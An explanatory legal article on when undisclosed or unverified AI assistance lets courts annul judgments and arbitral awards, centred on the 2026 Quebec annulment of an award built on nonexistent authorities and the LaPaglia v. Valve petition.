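# When undisclosed AI assistance becomes grounds to annul or overturn a decision

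## How a decision is annulled, and what help a decision-maker may have

Annulling a decision deprives it of legal effect. Lawyers also call this setting aside, vacating or quashing a decision, depending on the country and the kind of decision. Courts can annul the judgments of lower courts, the decisions of government bodies, and the awards of arbitrators. Arbitrators are private individuals whom the parties to a dispute appoint to settle it, and their decision, called an award, binds the parties. After annulling a decision, a court often remands the case, which means sending it back for a fresh decision by the same decision-maker or a new one.

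Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, judges, arbitrators and officials have had a tool that can summarise a case file and write a reasoned decision in minutes. Some have used it without telling the parties. Losing parties now ask courts to annul such decisions, and in April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on authorities that do not exist. Arguments about these cases easily confuse using AI with hiding its use or relying on material it invented. A judge can use AI openly and check everything, or use it secretly and still issue a decision without errors. A judge who has never used AI can still copy a case that AI invented from a lawyer's brief.

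### Appeal and annulment

In an appeal on the merits, a higher court decides whether the decision was right, and can replace it with its own. A challenge to how a decision was made is narrower. The court examines whether the right person made the decision, acted within their powers and heard both sides, and does not consider what it would have decided itself. Court judgments can usually be challenged in both ways. A court reviewing a government decision mostly considers only whether the decision was lawful, based on the administrative record, meaning the documents the government body had before it when it decided.

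Arbitration awards are the hardest decisions to challenge. Parties agree to arbitrate, often because they want a final answer, and legislatures hold them to that choice by giving courts only a few grounds for interfering. South Africa's Arbitration Act of 1965 lists three: misconduct by the arbitrator, a gross irregularity in the proceedings (or an excess of powers), and an award that a party obtained improperly. The US Federal Arbitration Act and the United Nations model law on arbitration contain similar short lists.

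A South African appeal over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business shows how far a short list of grounds for annulment can protect an award. The sellers claimed unpaid interest. The buyer admitted owing about R1.8 million of it, but said that it had paid a later instalment of R13.5 million by mistake and could set the interest off against that sum. The arbitrator, a senior attorney named Peter Reynolds, accepted the argument. Smalberger (2002), in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of Appeal, found that Reynolds should have rejected it, because the buyer had called no witnesses and had not proved its mistake. The error was "a cardinal one", but the award stood because an honest mistake of law or fact is not misconduct. Even a gross mistake is at most evidence of dishonesty or bias, which the party attacking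 the award must then prove. The same court took the same approach in January 2024 in Rabinowitz v Levy. As Netshipale reads that decision, judges should not interfere with an arbitrator's decision unless a serious procedural irregularity affects the fairness of the proceedings.

A judgment that relies on a precedent invented by AI contains an error of law, which an ordinary appeal can correct. An arbitral award with the same error may stand unless the losing party can present the invented precedent as evidence of a listed ground for annulment, for example that the arbitrator did not decide the case.

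### The four complaints

Challengers usually frame an AI case as one or more of four complaints. One is improper delegation, meaning that someone or something other than the appointed person made the decision. Parties choose a particular arbitrator, and the law gives its powers to a particular judge or official. None of them may pass that power on. The challenger must show that the decision-maker let a model's output settle the matter, not just that a model produced some of the words.

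Another complaint is that the reasons for a decision are missing, or that they rely on cases or facts that do not exist. The legal scholar Michael Hoeflich (2026), in *Ethical Issues with Judicial Use of Generative AI*, discusses H.C. v. Contreras, a California appeal of May 2026. The lower court had relied on a nonexistent case when it refused a protective order in a domestic abuse matter, and the appeal court reversed.

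Parties may also object to material they never saw. Fairness requires that each side be able to answer whatever the decision-maker relies on, but a language model can introduce facts, authorities and arguments that neither side put forward. Parties could object even to an accurate statistic that an arbitrator got from a chatbot after the hearing closed. Often, though, the unseen material is also false. Hoeflich, for example, quotes Senator Charles Grassley's complaint about a federal judge in Mississippi, whose order cited evidence missing from the record and sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the case.

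The last is the failure to disclose, where the decision-maker did not tell the parties that AI was used, and for what. Its force depends on whether a statute, contract or set of arbitration rules required disclosure. If none did, the silence serves mainly to support a charge of delegation. Some judges disclose their use of AI voluntarily. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, quotes a British tax judge who said in a 2025 decision that AI had helped to produce it. The judge explained that the case suited this method because it was a case-management matter decided on paper, with no live evidence and nobody's honesty in question.

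A court that finds a defect must still decide whether it undoes the decision. Under a materiality test, a defect does so only if it mattered enough to the reasoning, the outcome or the fairness of the process. Which of these the court looks at can change the result. In H.C. v. Contreras, the judges looked at the reasoning. They held that it is an abuse of discretion to rely "in material part" on fictional cases, and they reversed while accepting that the lower court might have reached the same result through genuine law. If they had looked only at the outcome, the order might have survived.

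Under a rule of automatic nullity, a defect makes the decision void even if it affected nothing. French law has such a rule for certain algorithmic government decisions that do not mention the algorithm. A challenger has to prove only the defect under this rule, while a materiality test also requires evidence of how the AI's text entered the reasoning, and that evidence is usually on the decision-maker's own computer.

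### Why language models invent citations

A language model writes by repeated prediction. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment (a word or part of one) based on the text so far, and the software picks a likely fragment, adds it and starts again. The probabilities come from training, in which developers adjust billions of numerical settings until the predictions fit a very large body of text, then adjust them further to make the answers more useful. The model does not look up law reports as it writes unless someone connects it to a search tool.

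Predicting the likeliest next words works badly for citations. Citations have a very regular form (two names, a volume, an abbreviation, a page and a year), and a model is trained on many thousands of examples, so it reproduces that form perfectly. But which page belongs to which case is a separate fact each time, and the training text may contain it only once or not at all. When the model has not learned the fact well, the likeliest continuation still looks exactly like a citation. The result is a hallucination, which is text that looks factual but is invented, such as a court case that does not exist.

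The same process will also generate the text of a nonexistent case on request. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database that Damien Charlotin keeps at the business school HEC Paris, records an example from Mata v. Avianca, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023. Lawyers had cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and opposing counsel questioned these, the lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more fake citations. Asking a chatbot whether its own citation is real is therefore a poor check.

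Legal research products reduce hallucinations by fetching real documents first and having the model write from them. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that such tools still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Newer models do better, but the errors that remain are harder to see. Nadia Hicks's *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) lists several that a careless human could also make: citing a real case for a point it does not make, relying on a precedent that another court has since set aside, and making a concession the client never needed to make.

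A wholly invented case is the error that most often reveals AI use, and lesser errors prove little. Jessica Mach (2026) reports in *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* that the Canadian research company Courtready checked nearly 2,500 decisions of Canada's Federal Court and found 38 that paired a case name with the wrong reference number. The company's co-founder, Tom Macintosh Zheng, said he raised the errors partly because he feared readers would blame AI for innocent mistakes.

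### The older rule on human assistants

Decision-makers had help with their writing long before language models existed. Judges in the United States and many other countries employ law clerks, typically recent graduates, who research the law, summarise the filings and often write a first draft of the judgment. The judge revises the draft, signs it and takes responsibility for it. The fact that a clerk wrote the draft is not in itself a reason to annul the judgment.

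The position is more delicate for arbitrators, because the parties have chosen a particular person, not whoever holds an office. The fullest treatment is in the same South African appeal, where the sellers also complained that Reynolds's assistant had written the award. The assistant, Dario Milo, describes the episode in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (2026). He was finishing his legal training in 1999 and now co-heads a law firm's AI disputes unit.

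The parties knew that Reynolds would have an assistant and agreed to pay R300 an hour for him, but nobody specified his duties. He took notes, did research, discussed the merits with Reynolds and wrote a first draft of the award while Reynolds was away in Cape Town. The sellers learned the extent of this from the two men's fee schedules, which arrived after the sellers had lost. They said they had expected someone to do roughly what a judge's registrar does, such as attending hearings and doing secretarial work.

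Smalberger held that an arbitrator may not delegate the decision unless the parties agree otherwise. An arbitrator may use an assistant, but should agree with the parties on what the assistant may do. Without such an agreement, the assistant should not take on tasks that may encroach on an arbitrator's normal functions. The assistant may not take over the decision-making under any circumstances. The ultimate question is "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues", which depends on the facts of each case.

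On the facts, Reynolds had. He swore that he had told Milo his views as the hearing went on, along with the result he had in mind, before Milo wrote anything. He then spent 15 hours on the draft, changing its structure and the passages he disagreed with. His fee schedule, which had prompted the challenge, listed some of this work as proof-reading, but he explained that it had been substantial redrafting. The sellers produced no contrary facts. The court believed him, noting that the hours in the schedule were consistent with his account, and the award survived because of what he had done with the draft. The respondents had also filed a lot of material about what judges' clerks do, especially in the United States, but Smalberger wrote that it served no purpose in deciding the appeal.

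Milo applies the same test to AI and sees "little doubt" that a court would set aside an award if the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision to a model. This is a prediction, though from a well-placed practitioner. The trainee's case differs from secret use of a chatbot because the parties had agreed to an assistant and knew he was in the room. An arbitrator who uses AI in secret has no such agreement and falls under the stricter default. Reynolds had also formed his views before the draft existed. An arbitrator who pastes in the pleadings, asks for an award and then edits it for 15 hours might end up with a very similar document, but the judgment leaves room for doubt about whose decision that would be. The court accepted that an assistant may influence an arbitrator, but not to the point where the assistant's view becomes the arbitrator's own.

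Some institutions have set stricter limits on help from AI than the South African court set on help from people. Quebec's courts jointly adopted guidelines in 2026. According to the lawyer Kyla Lee's *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (2026), they let judges use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, but forbid its use for drafting reasons. A judge there could not use a chatbot as Reynolds used Milo. Arbitration can allow more AI help because it rests on consent. Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for low-value construction disputes without witnesses. The model drafts an award, and a trained human arbitrator reviews and finalises it.

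### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database, the usual measure of hallucinations in legal filings, held 2,334 cases when Amanda Robert (2026) wrote about it on 23 November in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. In February, the US Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, cited the database and wrote that the problem showed "no sign of abating". The quarterly figures for 2026 have since fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and does not regard hallucinations as a major problem. The decline is probably real but smaller than it looks, because he keeps adding older rulings as he finds them.

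Nearly all of this concerns what parties file. Hicks reports that most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves and more than 800 involve lawyers. On 12 October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 entries in the United States, of which 885 concerned self-represented litigants, 587 involved a lawyer, and about 20 concerned everyone else. A false citation in a brief seldom decides a case. Charlotin told the news agency AFP that some lawyers who file false citations still win "because they were right on the merits" (Citizen Digital, *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*).

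Few of the entries are for judges. In *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, Pamela Langham (2026) counted the US entries as of 27 July and found that judges made up four of 524 in 2025 and four of 668 in the first seven months of 2026. Outside the United States, Charlotin lists the Quebec arbitrator and an insolvency tribunal in Mumbai, whose use of AI was only alleged.

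The figure for decision-makers is surely too low. An opposing lawyer or a judge can catch a false citation in a brief, but one in a judgment comes to light only if a losing party, a higher court or a journalist looks for it. The database also covers only rulings that discuss invented material, so a judge who used AI in secret and checked the output would not appear in it. British counts are also biased towards visible errors. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October. A search by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), included undisclosed use and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026. It also relied on published judgments, so it could find only what a judge had noticed and written down.

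## The Quebec arbitration award annulled in 2026

On 22 April 2026, Justice Martin Sheehan of the Quebec Superior Court annulled an arbitration award in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) (ARIHQ v. Santé Québec). The award's legal reasoning relied on authorities that do not exist, from which he concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his decision to AI. Sheehan accepted that arbitrators may use AI, and he did not treat the arbitrator's silence about it as a breach. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes the ruling as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning.

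### The claim and the award

Centre de Santé Osman houses adults under contract with a Montreal health authority that is now part of Santé Québec, the provincial health agency. Osman signed two agreements with the authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. It sought about CAD 1,225,000 for the period in between, when it had declared places available.

Such claims fell under a 2018 national agreement negotiated between the health ministry and ARIHQ, the association that represents residences like Osman. A residence that could not settle a disagreement informally had 90 days from the event, or from learning of it, to send a written notice. The authority refused to pay in August 2021 and confirmed its refusal that November. ARIHQ sent the notice on 1 August 2024, nearly three years later.

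Under the agreement, unresolved disputes went to a single arbitrator chosen by the parties from a list of ten. Michel Jeanniot, a lawyer, heard the parties for half a day in July 2025. On 8 August he dismissed the claim because the notice was late, without considering whether the authority owed Osman anything.

Quebec gives people three years to sue over a contract, and article 2884 of its Civil Code bars them from agreeing on a different limitation period. Jeanniot reasoned that this ban did not apply because the 90 days were a forfeiture period, meaning a deadline that the parties had set for themselves, and that courts accept such deadlines when they are clear, negotiated and reasonable. He cited an article, three court judgments and an earlier arbitration award in support.

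None of the five sources exists. Nobody could find the article, which Jeanniot attributed to the legal scholar Frédéric Bachand, whose surname the award misspelled. The reference numbers of the three judgments belong to real decisions on unrelated subjects. SOQUIJ, Quebec's legal information service, confirmed that the cited arbitration award did not exist. A real labour ruling had a similar number, but its 30-day limit came from a statute, whereas Jeanniot had cited his example as a limit set by contract. Jeanniot's other case references appeared only in his summary of the parties' arguments.

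### Why the public-policy argument failed

ARIHQ and Osman applied for annulment in early November 2025, just inside Quebec's three-month limit. Quebec law, like South Africa's, allows courts to annul an award only on a short list of grounds. The applicants relied on two of these at the hearing. They had withdrawn a third argument, that Jeanniot had denied them the chance to be heard.

They argued first that the award was contrary to public policy because it enforced a 90-day limit where the law requires three years. Sheehan rejected this because an arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment, even when it concerns a rule of public policy. Following the Supreme Court of Canada, he asked whether the award's result conflicted with fundamental principles, not whether its reasons were accurate.

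He then found that it did not. In 2012 the Quebec Court of Appeal had upheld a construction contract that gave contractors 120 days to notify a claim, and had rejected the same argument from article 2884. The right to sue does not exist until the contractor gives proper notice, so there is no limitation period for the contract to shorten. The ordinary three-year period begins once the contractor gives notice. The 90-day notice in the health agreement was also a precondition for claiming.

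Sheehan's analysis shows that Jeanniot was wrong to call the time limit a forfeiture period, since only legislation can create one. It also shows that a real Court of Appeal judgment supported his result, although the award cited invented judgments instead.

### How the judge got from invented citations to delegation

The applicants' other ground was article 646 of the Code of Civil Procedure, under which a court can annul an award if the arbitrator did not follow the applicable procedure. The health authority replied that using AI is not one of the listed grounds. Sheehan agreed, but said that any significant breach of the procedure the parties had agreed on, including one during deliberations, could qualify if it put the integrity of the arbitration in question.

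He therefore had to explain why delegating work to an AI tool would breach the parties' agreement. He first argued that parties choose an arbitrator for that person's expertise and experience, and may expect that person to decide. He then argued that writing the reasons is part of deciding, and quoted the Court of Appeal's remark that people who try to justify a first impression often discover that it was wrong. On this view, an arbitrator who delegates the writing loses a check on the decision.

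Sheehan also relied on the secrecy of deliberations to conclude that arbitrators may not pass on their power to decide. Quebec arbitrators must keep their deliberations secret, and in 2010 the Court of Appeal held that this duty bars them from discussing the case with third parties once they have begun to consider their decision. The purpose was to ensure that an award reflects "the opinion of the arbitrators alone". Sheehan added that an arbitrator who types a case into an AI tool may breach secrecy directly, because the tool stores the information and may reveal it to other users. That claim is too sweeping, since what a provider keeps depends on the product and the contract, but his main point about outside influence does not rely on it.

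Sheehan said that arbitrators may use researchers, clerks and translators, get help with citations, and draw on notes the lawyers prepared, even though a strict reading of the secrecy rule would exclude law clerks. But arbitrators must remain responsible for the drafting, so that nobody could conclude that a third party had taken over the reasons. This is close to the South African ruling on Reynolds and his trainee, though Sheehan put more weight on who writes. He held that the chosen arbitrator should not delegate drafting the award, so a trainee's full first draft might be less acceptable in Montreal than it was in South Africa.

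The health authority also cited Federal Court rulings upholding immigration decisions made with Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that displays applicants' files to officers. Sheehan found that these rulings did not help the authority. In those cases, the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the immigration department said the tool contained no AI for decision-making.

He also did not accept that the applicants needed an expert to prove that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were fictitious. In a civil case, they only had to show that something was more likely than not. Anyone could follow the authorities' reference numbers and see that they led elsewhere.

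That reasoning shows convincingly that the cases do not exist, and almost as convincingly that AI produced the citations. Five well-formed citations to nonexistent cases are hard to explain any other way, and Jeanniot has since confirmed that he used an AI tool. The reasoning gives weaker support for the conclusion that AI generated the decision itself. Sheehan thought that conclusion unavoidable because every authority Jeanniot relied on was invented. But the judgment records no testimony from Jeanniot, and no drafts or prompts that would show what he had decided before he used the tool.

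A court could ask for that evidence. *You Couldn't Make it Up*, a post on the Canadian legal blog Administrative Law Matters, argues that invented citations may justify lifting the secrecy of deliberations and requiring the decision-maker to explain how they used AI, including the prompts. Without such an order, the secrecy meant to keep outsiders out of the decision also hides whether an outsider took part in it. If the citations had been real, the applicants would have had almost nothing to start from, a problem at the centre of the US case LaPaglia v. Valve.

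### When AI use is too minor to matter

Sheehan did not hold that every award with wrong references or AI drafting must fall, unlike the rule in India, where a decision that cites invented cases is void. In Quebec the court weighs three things:

- the nature of the breach, in light of the arbitration procedure in question;
- whether the breach harmed the integrity of that procedure;
- how far it affected the award itself.

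A formal irregularity does not lead to annulment if it caused no prejudice and could not have affected the outcome. He mentioned minimal use of AI and use on a less important issue as examples of cases where an award might stand. He set no threshold for either, so the test will depend heavily on the facts.

Jeanniot's award failed on all three counts. The breach was serious because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning, and it could damage the parties' confidence in the result and in arbitration generally. Sheehan wrote that a party could reasonably think that checking the decisions more thoroughly would have led Jeanniot to reconsider. He concluded that the breach had probably affected the outcome significantly.

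This last finding is the least secure part of the judgment because it moves from what a party could reasonably believe to what probably happened. It has some support, since another arbitrator had reached a different result on the same question in a similar dispute. But if Jeanniot had checked his citations and found them false, he might also have found the 2012 judgment and dismissed the claim anyway. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a commentary on the case, describes a direct causal link between the irregularity and the outcome, which is more than the evidence established. The damage to the process is easier to defend as a reason for annulment because it does not require guessing what Jeanniot would have done.

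Sheehan also suggested that judgments and government decisions might be safer from this complaint than awards. Even if the procedure was defective, an appeal court may uphold a judgment that contains no error, and a court reviewing a government decision may uphold it as reasonable. He left the point open. The difference follows, oddly, from the rule that usually protects awards. Because a court may not examine whether an arbitrator was right, it cannot uphold an award with a procedural defect on the ground that the result was correct.

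Courts elsewhere may find the reasoning useful. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Quebec provision closely resembles those in the United Nations model law and the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign awards. The drafters of the model law thought courts could annul an award for a procedural breach whether or not it was material, but most courts require a serious defect or a link to the outcome.

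Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days, by 21 June 2026. The commentaries by Mayer Brown and Wolters Kluwer mention neither an appeal nor a new award. The new arbitrator will consider the same late notice and could lawfully dismiss the claim again.

### Whether "delegation" describes what the arbitrator did

Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot gave a different account to the trade publication Global Arbitration Review. He said that he drafted the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, and only afterwards asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He admitted that he had not checked the authorities, because he trusted the service.

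If that is accurate, he did not delegate the decision to dismiss the claim. The South African court would ask whether he had exercised his own judgment, and he could say he had done so before the tool produced anything. His failure to check would then look more like an honest mistake, which is not enough to annul an award in South Africa.

The text of the award gives him some support. Its early paragraphs rely on freedom of contract and the need for quick, predictable procedures, and the passages that Sheehan quoted cite no particular case. The later paragraphs are harder to reconcile with his account because the invented material extends beyond the footnotes. Whole sentences describe what the Court of Appeal and the Superior Court supposedly held, for instance that such clauses are valid if they are clear and reasonable. Jeanniot then applied those criteria to the 90-day clause. His drafts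 would show whether the tool wrote these sentences, and so supplied part of the legal test, or whether he wrote them and the tool attached cases to them, which would mean that he described rulings he had not read.

Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had handed his authority to someone or something else, and that he had "abdicated his role of reviewing the outcome", in the translation given by Daily Jus' *No Delegation of Judgment* (2026). Jeanniot's admission fully supports only the second finding. The first depends on how much of an arbitrator's work counts as deciding. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators takes a broad view. Its guideline, quoted in Arbitration Matters' *Arbitrator's use of AI in award undermined arbitral process, justified annulment*, advises tribunals not to delegate legal research to AI if it could influence their decisions. By that standard, Jeanniot delegated his authority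 even on his own account, though the guideline is not law. The guidelines that Quebec's courts later adopted for judges are more moderate. According to Lee, they let a judge use AI to find information within a specified set of sources, but not for legal reasoning. Asking for authorities to support a finished argument involves some searching and some legal reasoning.

"Unverified reasons" describes the proven fault in Jeanniot's award more accurately than "delegation" does. Wolters Kluwer concludes that if Jeanniot had verified the authorities, his use of AI in drafting would not by itself have justified annulment. An arbitrator could ask a model to decide the whole case, check that every citation is real and sign the result. That arbitrator would have delegated far more than Jeanniot says he did, but the losing party would probably never find out. The principle Sheehan stated would cover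 that arbitrator, but the kind of evidence Sheehan relied on would be missing.

This ground for annulment depends on what the parties agreed, so they can also change it. Arbitration Matters suggests that parties who expressly allow AI to make some or all of the decision would have very little room to seek annulment on this basis.

### The same facts under English law

A party can challenge an award under England's Arbitration Act 1996 by arguing that the arbitrators lacked jurisdiction (section 67), that a serious irregularity caused substantial injustice (section 68), or that the arbitrators made an error of law (section 69) (de Brugiere, 2015, *English Courts Set Aside Award on Grounds of Serious Irregularity*). Parties to international arbitrations in London usually exclude section 69 by contract, so a challenge over invented authorities would normally have to use section 68. English courts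 treat section 68 as a "long stop" for exceptional cases (Ahmed and Hamed, 2025, *Section 68*).

ARIHQ and Osman could probably establish an irregularity. Section 33 requires arbitrators to treat the parties fairly and give each a reasonable opportunity to present its case, and neither side saw Jeanniot's authorities before the award. Mayer Brown compares this with P v D, a 2019 case in which the High Court set aside an award based on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. The health authority could answer that the parties had fully argued the 90-day clause and that an arbitrator may do some legal research on a point already in dispute, but that answer is weaker when the research is fictitious. Section 68 also covers irregularities that the tribunal admits, and Jeanniot has admitted that he did not check the references.

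Substantial injustice is the harder requirement. The challenger must show that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion without the irregularity. Jeanniot's account, which came too late to matter in Quebec, could save the award. If he had already decided the case from the contract, the citations did not affect the result. The applicants would reply that they could have exposed the citations within minutes had he disclosed them, leaving him without authority for his view. The health authority would produce the 2012 judgment to show that he was entitled to reach the same result. The "might well" test helps the applicants, since they need not prove that he would have changed his mind. Even so, the award would have a better chance of surviving in London than it had in Montreal.

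Under section 73, a party that continues with an arbitration without objecting loses the right to complain later, unless it did not know of the problem and could not have discovered it with reasonable diligence. This would not hurt ARIHQ and Osman, who first saw the citations in the award. But if the health authority's lawyers had put the invented cases in their brief and Jeanniot had copied them, applicants who had not checked the citations might lose their challenge, because looking them up takes only minutes. Mayer Brown draws this warning from Thyssen v Mariana, a 2005 case in which the court applied the rule strictly to a complaint about fabricated evidence. A party can also invoke section 68 if its opponent obtained the award by fraud, but it then needs cogent evidence that the opponent meant to deceive, which would not be the case if a lawyer had trusted a chatbot.

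An English court would have had to extend the deadline before it could consider Jeanniot's citations. The Act gives challengers 28 days from the award, and the applicants took almost three months.

### The same facts under French law

French law is closer to Sheehan's reasoning. Article 1520 of the Code of Civil Procedure lists the grounds for annulling international awards, and article 1492 lists similar grounds for domestic ones. Mayer Brown identifies three grounds in article 1520 that could apply to AI use.

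One ground is that the arbitrator did not comply with the mandate the parties gave. A challenger could use it by showing that AI in effect replaced the arbitrator or determined the outcome. Article 1450 strengthens this argument because it allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator. By Jeanniot's account, a natural person did decide, so the challenger would have to persuade the court to infer otherwise from the citations, as Sheehan did.

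Another ground is a breach of the adversarial principle, which entitles each party to discuss whatever the tribunal relies on. This fits the Quebec facts better because the applicants would not have to prove who made the decision, only that the parties had no chance to debate AI-generated material on which the award depended. They had no chance to debate Jeanniot's five authorities, which were the only ones he cited for his own legal analysis. The health authority could still object that the parties had debated the underlying point and that the citations merely supported a conclusion he had already reached. The adversarial argument is close to the right-to-be-heard argument that ARIHQ and Osman withdrew in Montreal, and it might have been their best one in Paris.

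The remaining possible ground is international public policy, which French courts have used against awards obtained through procedural fraud, such as forged documents. It would fit a case in which a party knowingly gave the arbitrator invented cases, but it fits Jeanniot's award poorly because neither party supplied the false citations and he says he believed they were real.

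## LaPaglia v. Valve and the problem of proving that AI was used

The applicants in Quebec could prove their case by looking up reference numbers, because the arbitrator had cited judgments that do not exist. On 8 April 2025, John LaPaglia, an American who buys computer games, asked a federal court in California to vacate an award with less clear evidence. He suspected that the arbitrator had let ChatGPT decide his case, but he could not point to any invented precedents. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) describes his petition as the first to raise in court the question of whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the job. The court dismissed the petition without deciding that question.

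### The award and the clues

LaPaglia bought games through Steam, Valve Corporation's online store. He claimed that Valve had used a monopoly to keep prices high, sold him a defective game and refused him a refund. Valve's standard terms required such disputes to go to arbitration. Michael Saydah, an arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association, heard LaPaglia's claims together with those of 22 other customers over ten days in December 2024. He issued a 29-page award in Valve's favour on 7 January 2025, 15 days after the last brief arrived.

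In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, LaPaglia's lawyer, Xinlin Li Morrow (2025), used circumstantial evidence to argue that Saydah had used AI. Saydah had to master a 2,000-page transcript over Christmas and New Year. He had told the parties during a break that he wanted to finish before a trip to the Galápagos, and he issued the award on the day he was due to leave. He had also mentioned using ChatGPT to save time when writing a short article about his aviation club.

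The award contained facts that, according to Morrow, nobody had raised at the hearing. Saydah wrote that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with "more mature content like horror elements", that Sony and Microsoft had formed a cloud-gaming partnership "just last year", and that Chinese and American companies were racing for the Chinese market. He gave no source for these claims. A law clerk then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and its answer leaned towards AI.

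### The legal argument

Section 10 of the Federal Arbitration Act lists the few grounds on which a US court may vacate an award. Section 10(a)(3) applies if the arbitrators refused to hear "evidence pertinent and material to the controversy" or misbehaved in some other way that prejudiced a party. Section 10(a)(4) applies if they exceeded their powers, or used them so badly that they made no final and definite award on the matter before them.

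Morrow based the AI argument on section 10(a)(4). An arbitrator's powers come from the contract, and Valve's terms promised "a neutral arbitrator" who would supply a written decision and a statement of reasons. Morrow argued that customers who accepted those terms expected a human to weigh the evidence, so an arbitrator who let a machine find the facts had exceeded the powers the contract gave. The word "neutral" adds little, since it only means having no stake in the result. "Arbitrator" matters more, because hardly anyone accepting the terms would have imagined anything but a person. The argument is still weaker than the one that later succeeded in Quebec, where the parties picked a named lawyer from a list of ten, because a customer who clicks through standard terms does not choose an arbitrator for their expertise.

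Morrow also relied on Move v. Citigroup, a 2016 case in which a federal appeals court vacated an award because one of the arbitrators had lied about his qualifications. The court did not require proof that the impostor had changed the result, since nobody could know how he had influenced his colleagues. That reasoning would help people challenging AI-assisted awards, who can rarely show what the award would have been without the model. But LaPaglia's case was harder because the AI's involvement was itself in doubt, whereas the court in Move knew there had been an impostor and was unsure only of his effect.

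LaPaglia's complaint under section 10(a)(3) concerned an expert report based on Valve's own data. He said the report showed a market share high enough to presume a monopoly. Saydah had ordered Valve to produce the report but then refused to admit it. Valve's expert, working from public estimates, had put the share at 22% to 23%.

Morrow could also have challenged the unsourced facts under section 10(a)(3). They concerned how much competition Valve faced, which was central to the case, and neither side had a chance to respond to them. That objection would apply whether Saydah got the facts from a chatbot, an old magazine or his own memory, so LaPaglia would not have needed to prove any use of AI. He would still have had to show prejudice, and Morrow had made that harder by calling the Roblox passage "only tangentially related" to the dispute.

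### Valve's reply and the dismissal

Valve answered that LaPaglia had only conjecture and a chatbot's opinion. Saydah could have written the decision quickly because he used a template or worked through the holidays, and odd phrasing does not show that a machine wrote it, according to Esports Legal News (2025). *Iffy Claim* (2025), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes Valve's lawyers as noting that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who represented LaPaglia in the arbitration for filing a brief with AI-fabricated citations. They added that the petition included a quotation that does not appear in the 1853 Virginia case it cited. The post traced the quotation to an annotation in an old printed volume, which a legal AI company reproduces on its website.

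These points embarrassed LaPaglia's side but have no bearing on what Saydah did. Valve also overstated its case by calling the clerk's question to ChatGPT the "only purported evidence", since the petition also listed the unsourced facts.

On 9 December 2025, Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act governs how federal courts treat awards but does not itself give them jurisdiction. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that a party needs some other basis. Under the Supreme Court's 2022 decision in Badgerow v. Walters, a court cannot find that basis in the underlying dispute, so LaPaglia's federal antitrust claims did not help him. Federal courts can also hear disputes between citizens of different states, but only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and one customer's overpayments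 for games fell short.

LaPaglia could still have tried a state court after the dismissal, but eleven months had passed by then. The federal Act allows three months to challenge an award, and California allows 100 days. Consumers with similar suspicions will usually have to start in a state court, since few of their claims exceed $75,000.

Bloomberg Government's survey, published two months after the dismissal, mentions no other US petition of this kind. In it, law professor David Horton doubts that even a hallucinated citation "would be enough" under the Act, because courts generally may not examine an arbitrator's reasoning. If he is right, a US court might have upheld the Quebec award, and LaPaglia would probably have lost on the merits too.

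### What the circumstances prove

The speed of the award is weak evidence that Saydah used AI. He needed to write about two pages a day, and he could have begun during the hearing. He also did not write 23 separate awards. Morrow acknowledged that another customer's award contained the same Roblox paragraph word for word, and LaPaglia complains in the petition that Saydah forgot his separate claim about the defective game. A tired person reusing one text could easily make that mistake. The omission might have supported a different argument under section 10(a)(4), that Saydah did not make a final award on everything before him. That argument also would have required no proof about AI.

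The remark about the aviation club shows that Saydah knew how to use ChatGPT and liked the time it saved, and the trip gave him a reason to hurry. Together they make AI use more plausible, but many professionals in 2025 had used a chatbot and had a holiday coming up.

The facts from outside the record are the best clues, though they are weaker than they first appear. Morrow called the Roblox statement untrue, saying that Roblox is a children's game without horror, but Roblox is a platform where users publish their own games, and horror games are among its popular ones. The Sony statement is stronger evidence. The two companies announced such a partnership in May 2019, more than five years before the award. A language model trained on articles from that time could easily reproduce "just last year", but so could a person copying from an old web page. Either way, Saydah used material that the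 parties had not seen and failed to check it.

Aceris Law's *When Arbitrators Use AI* (2025) is similarly cautious. It compares the allegations with guidelines from two arbitration bodies and concludes that, even if everything LaPaglia alleged were true, drafting with ChatGPT would not in itself be improper, provided that Saydah made the decisions himself. Using outside facts without telling the parties would be harder to excuse.

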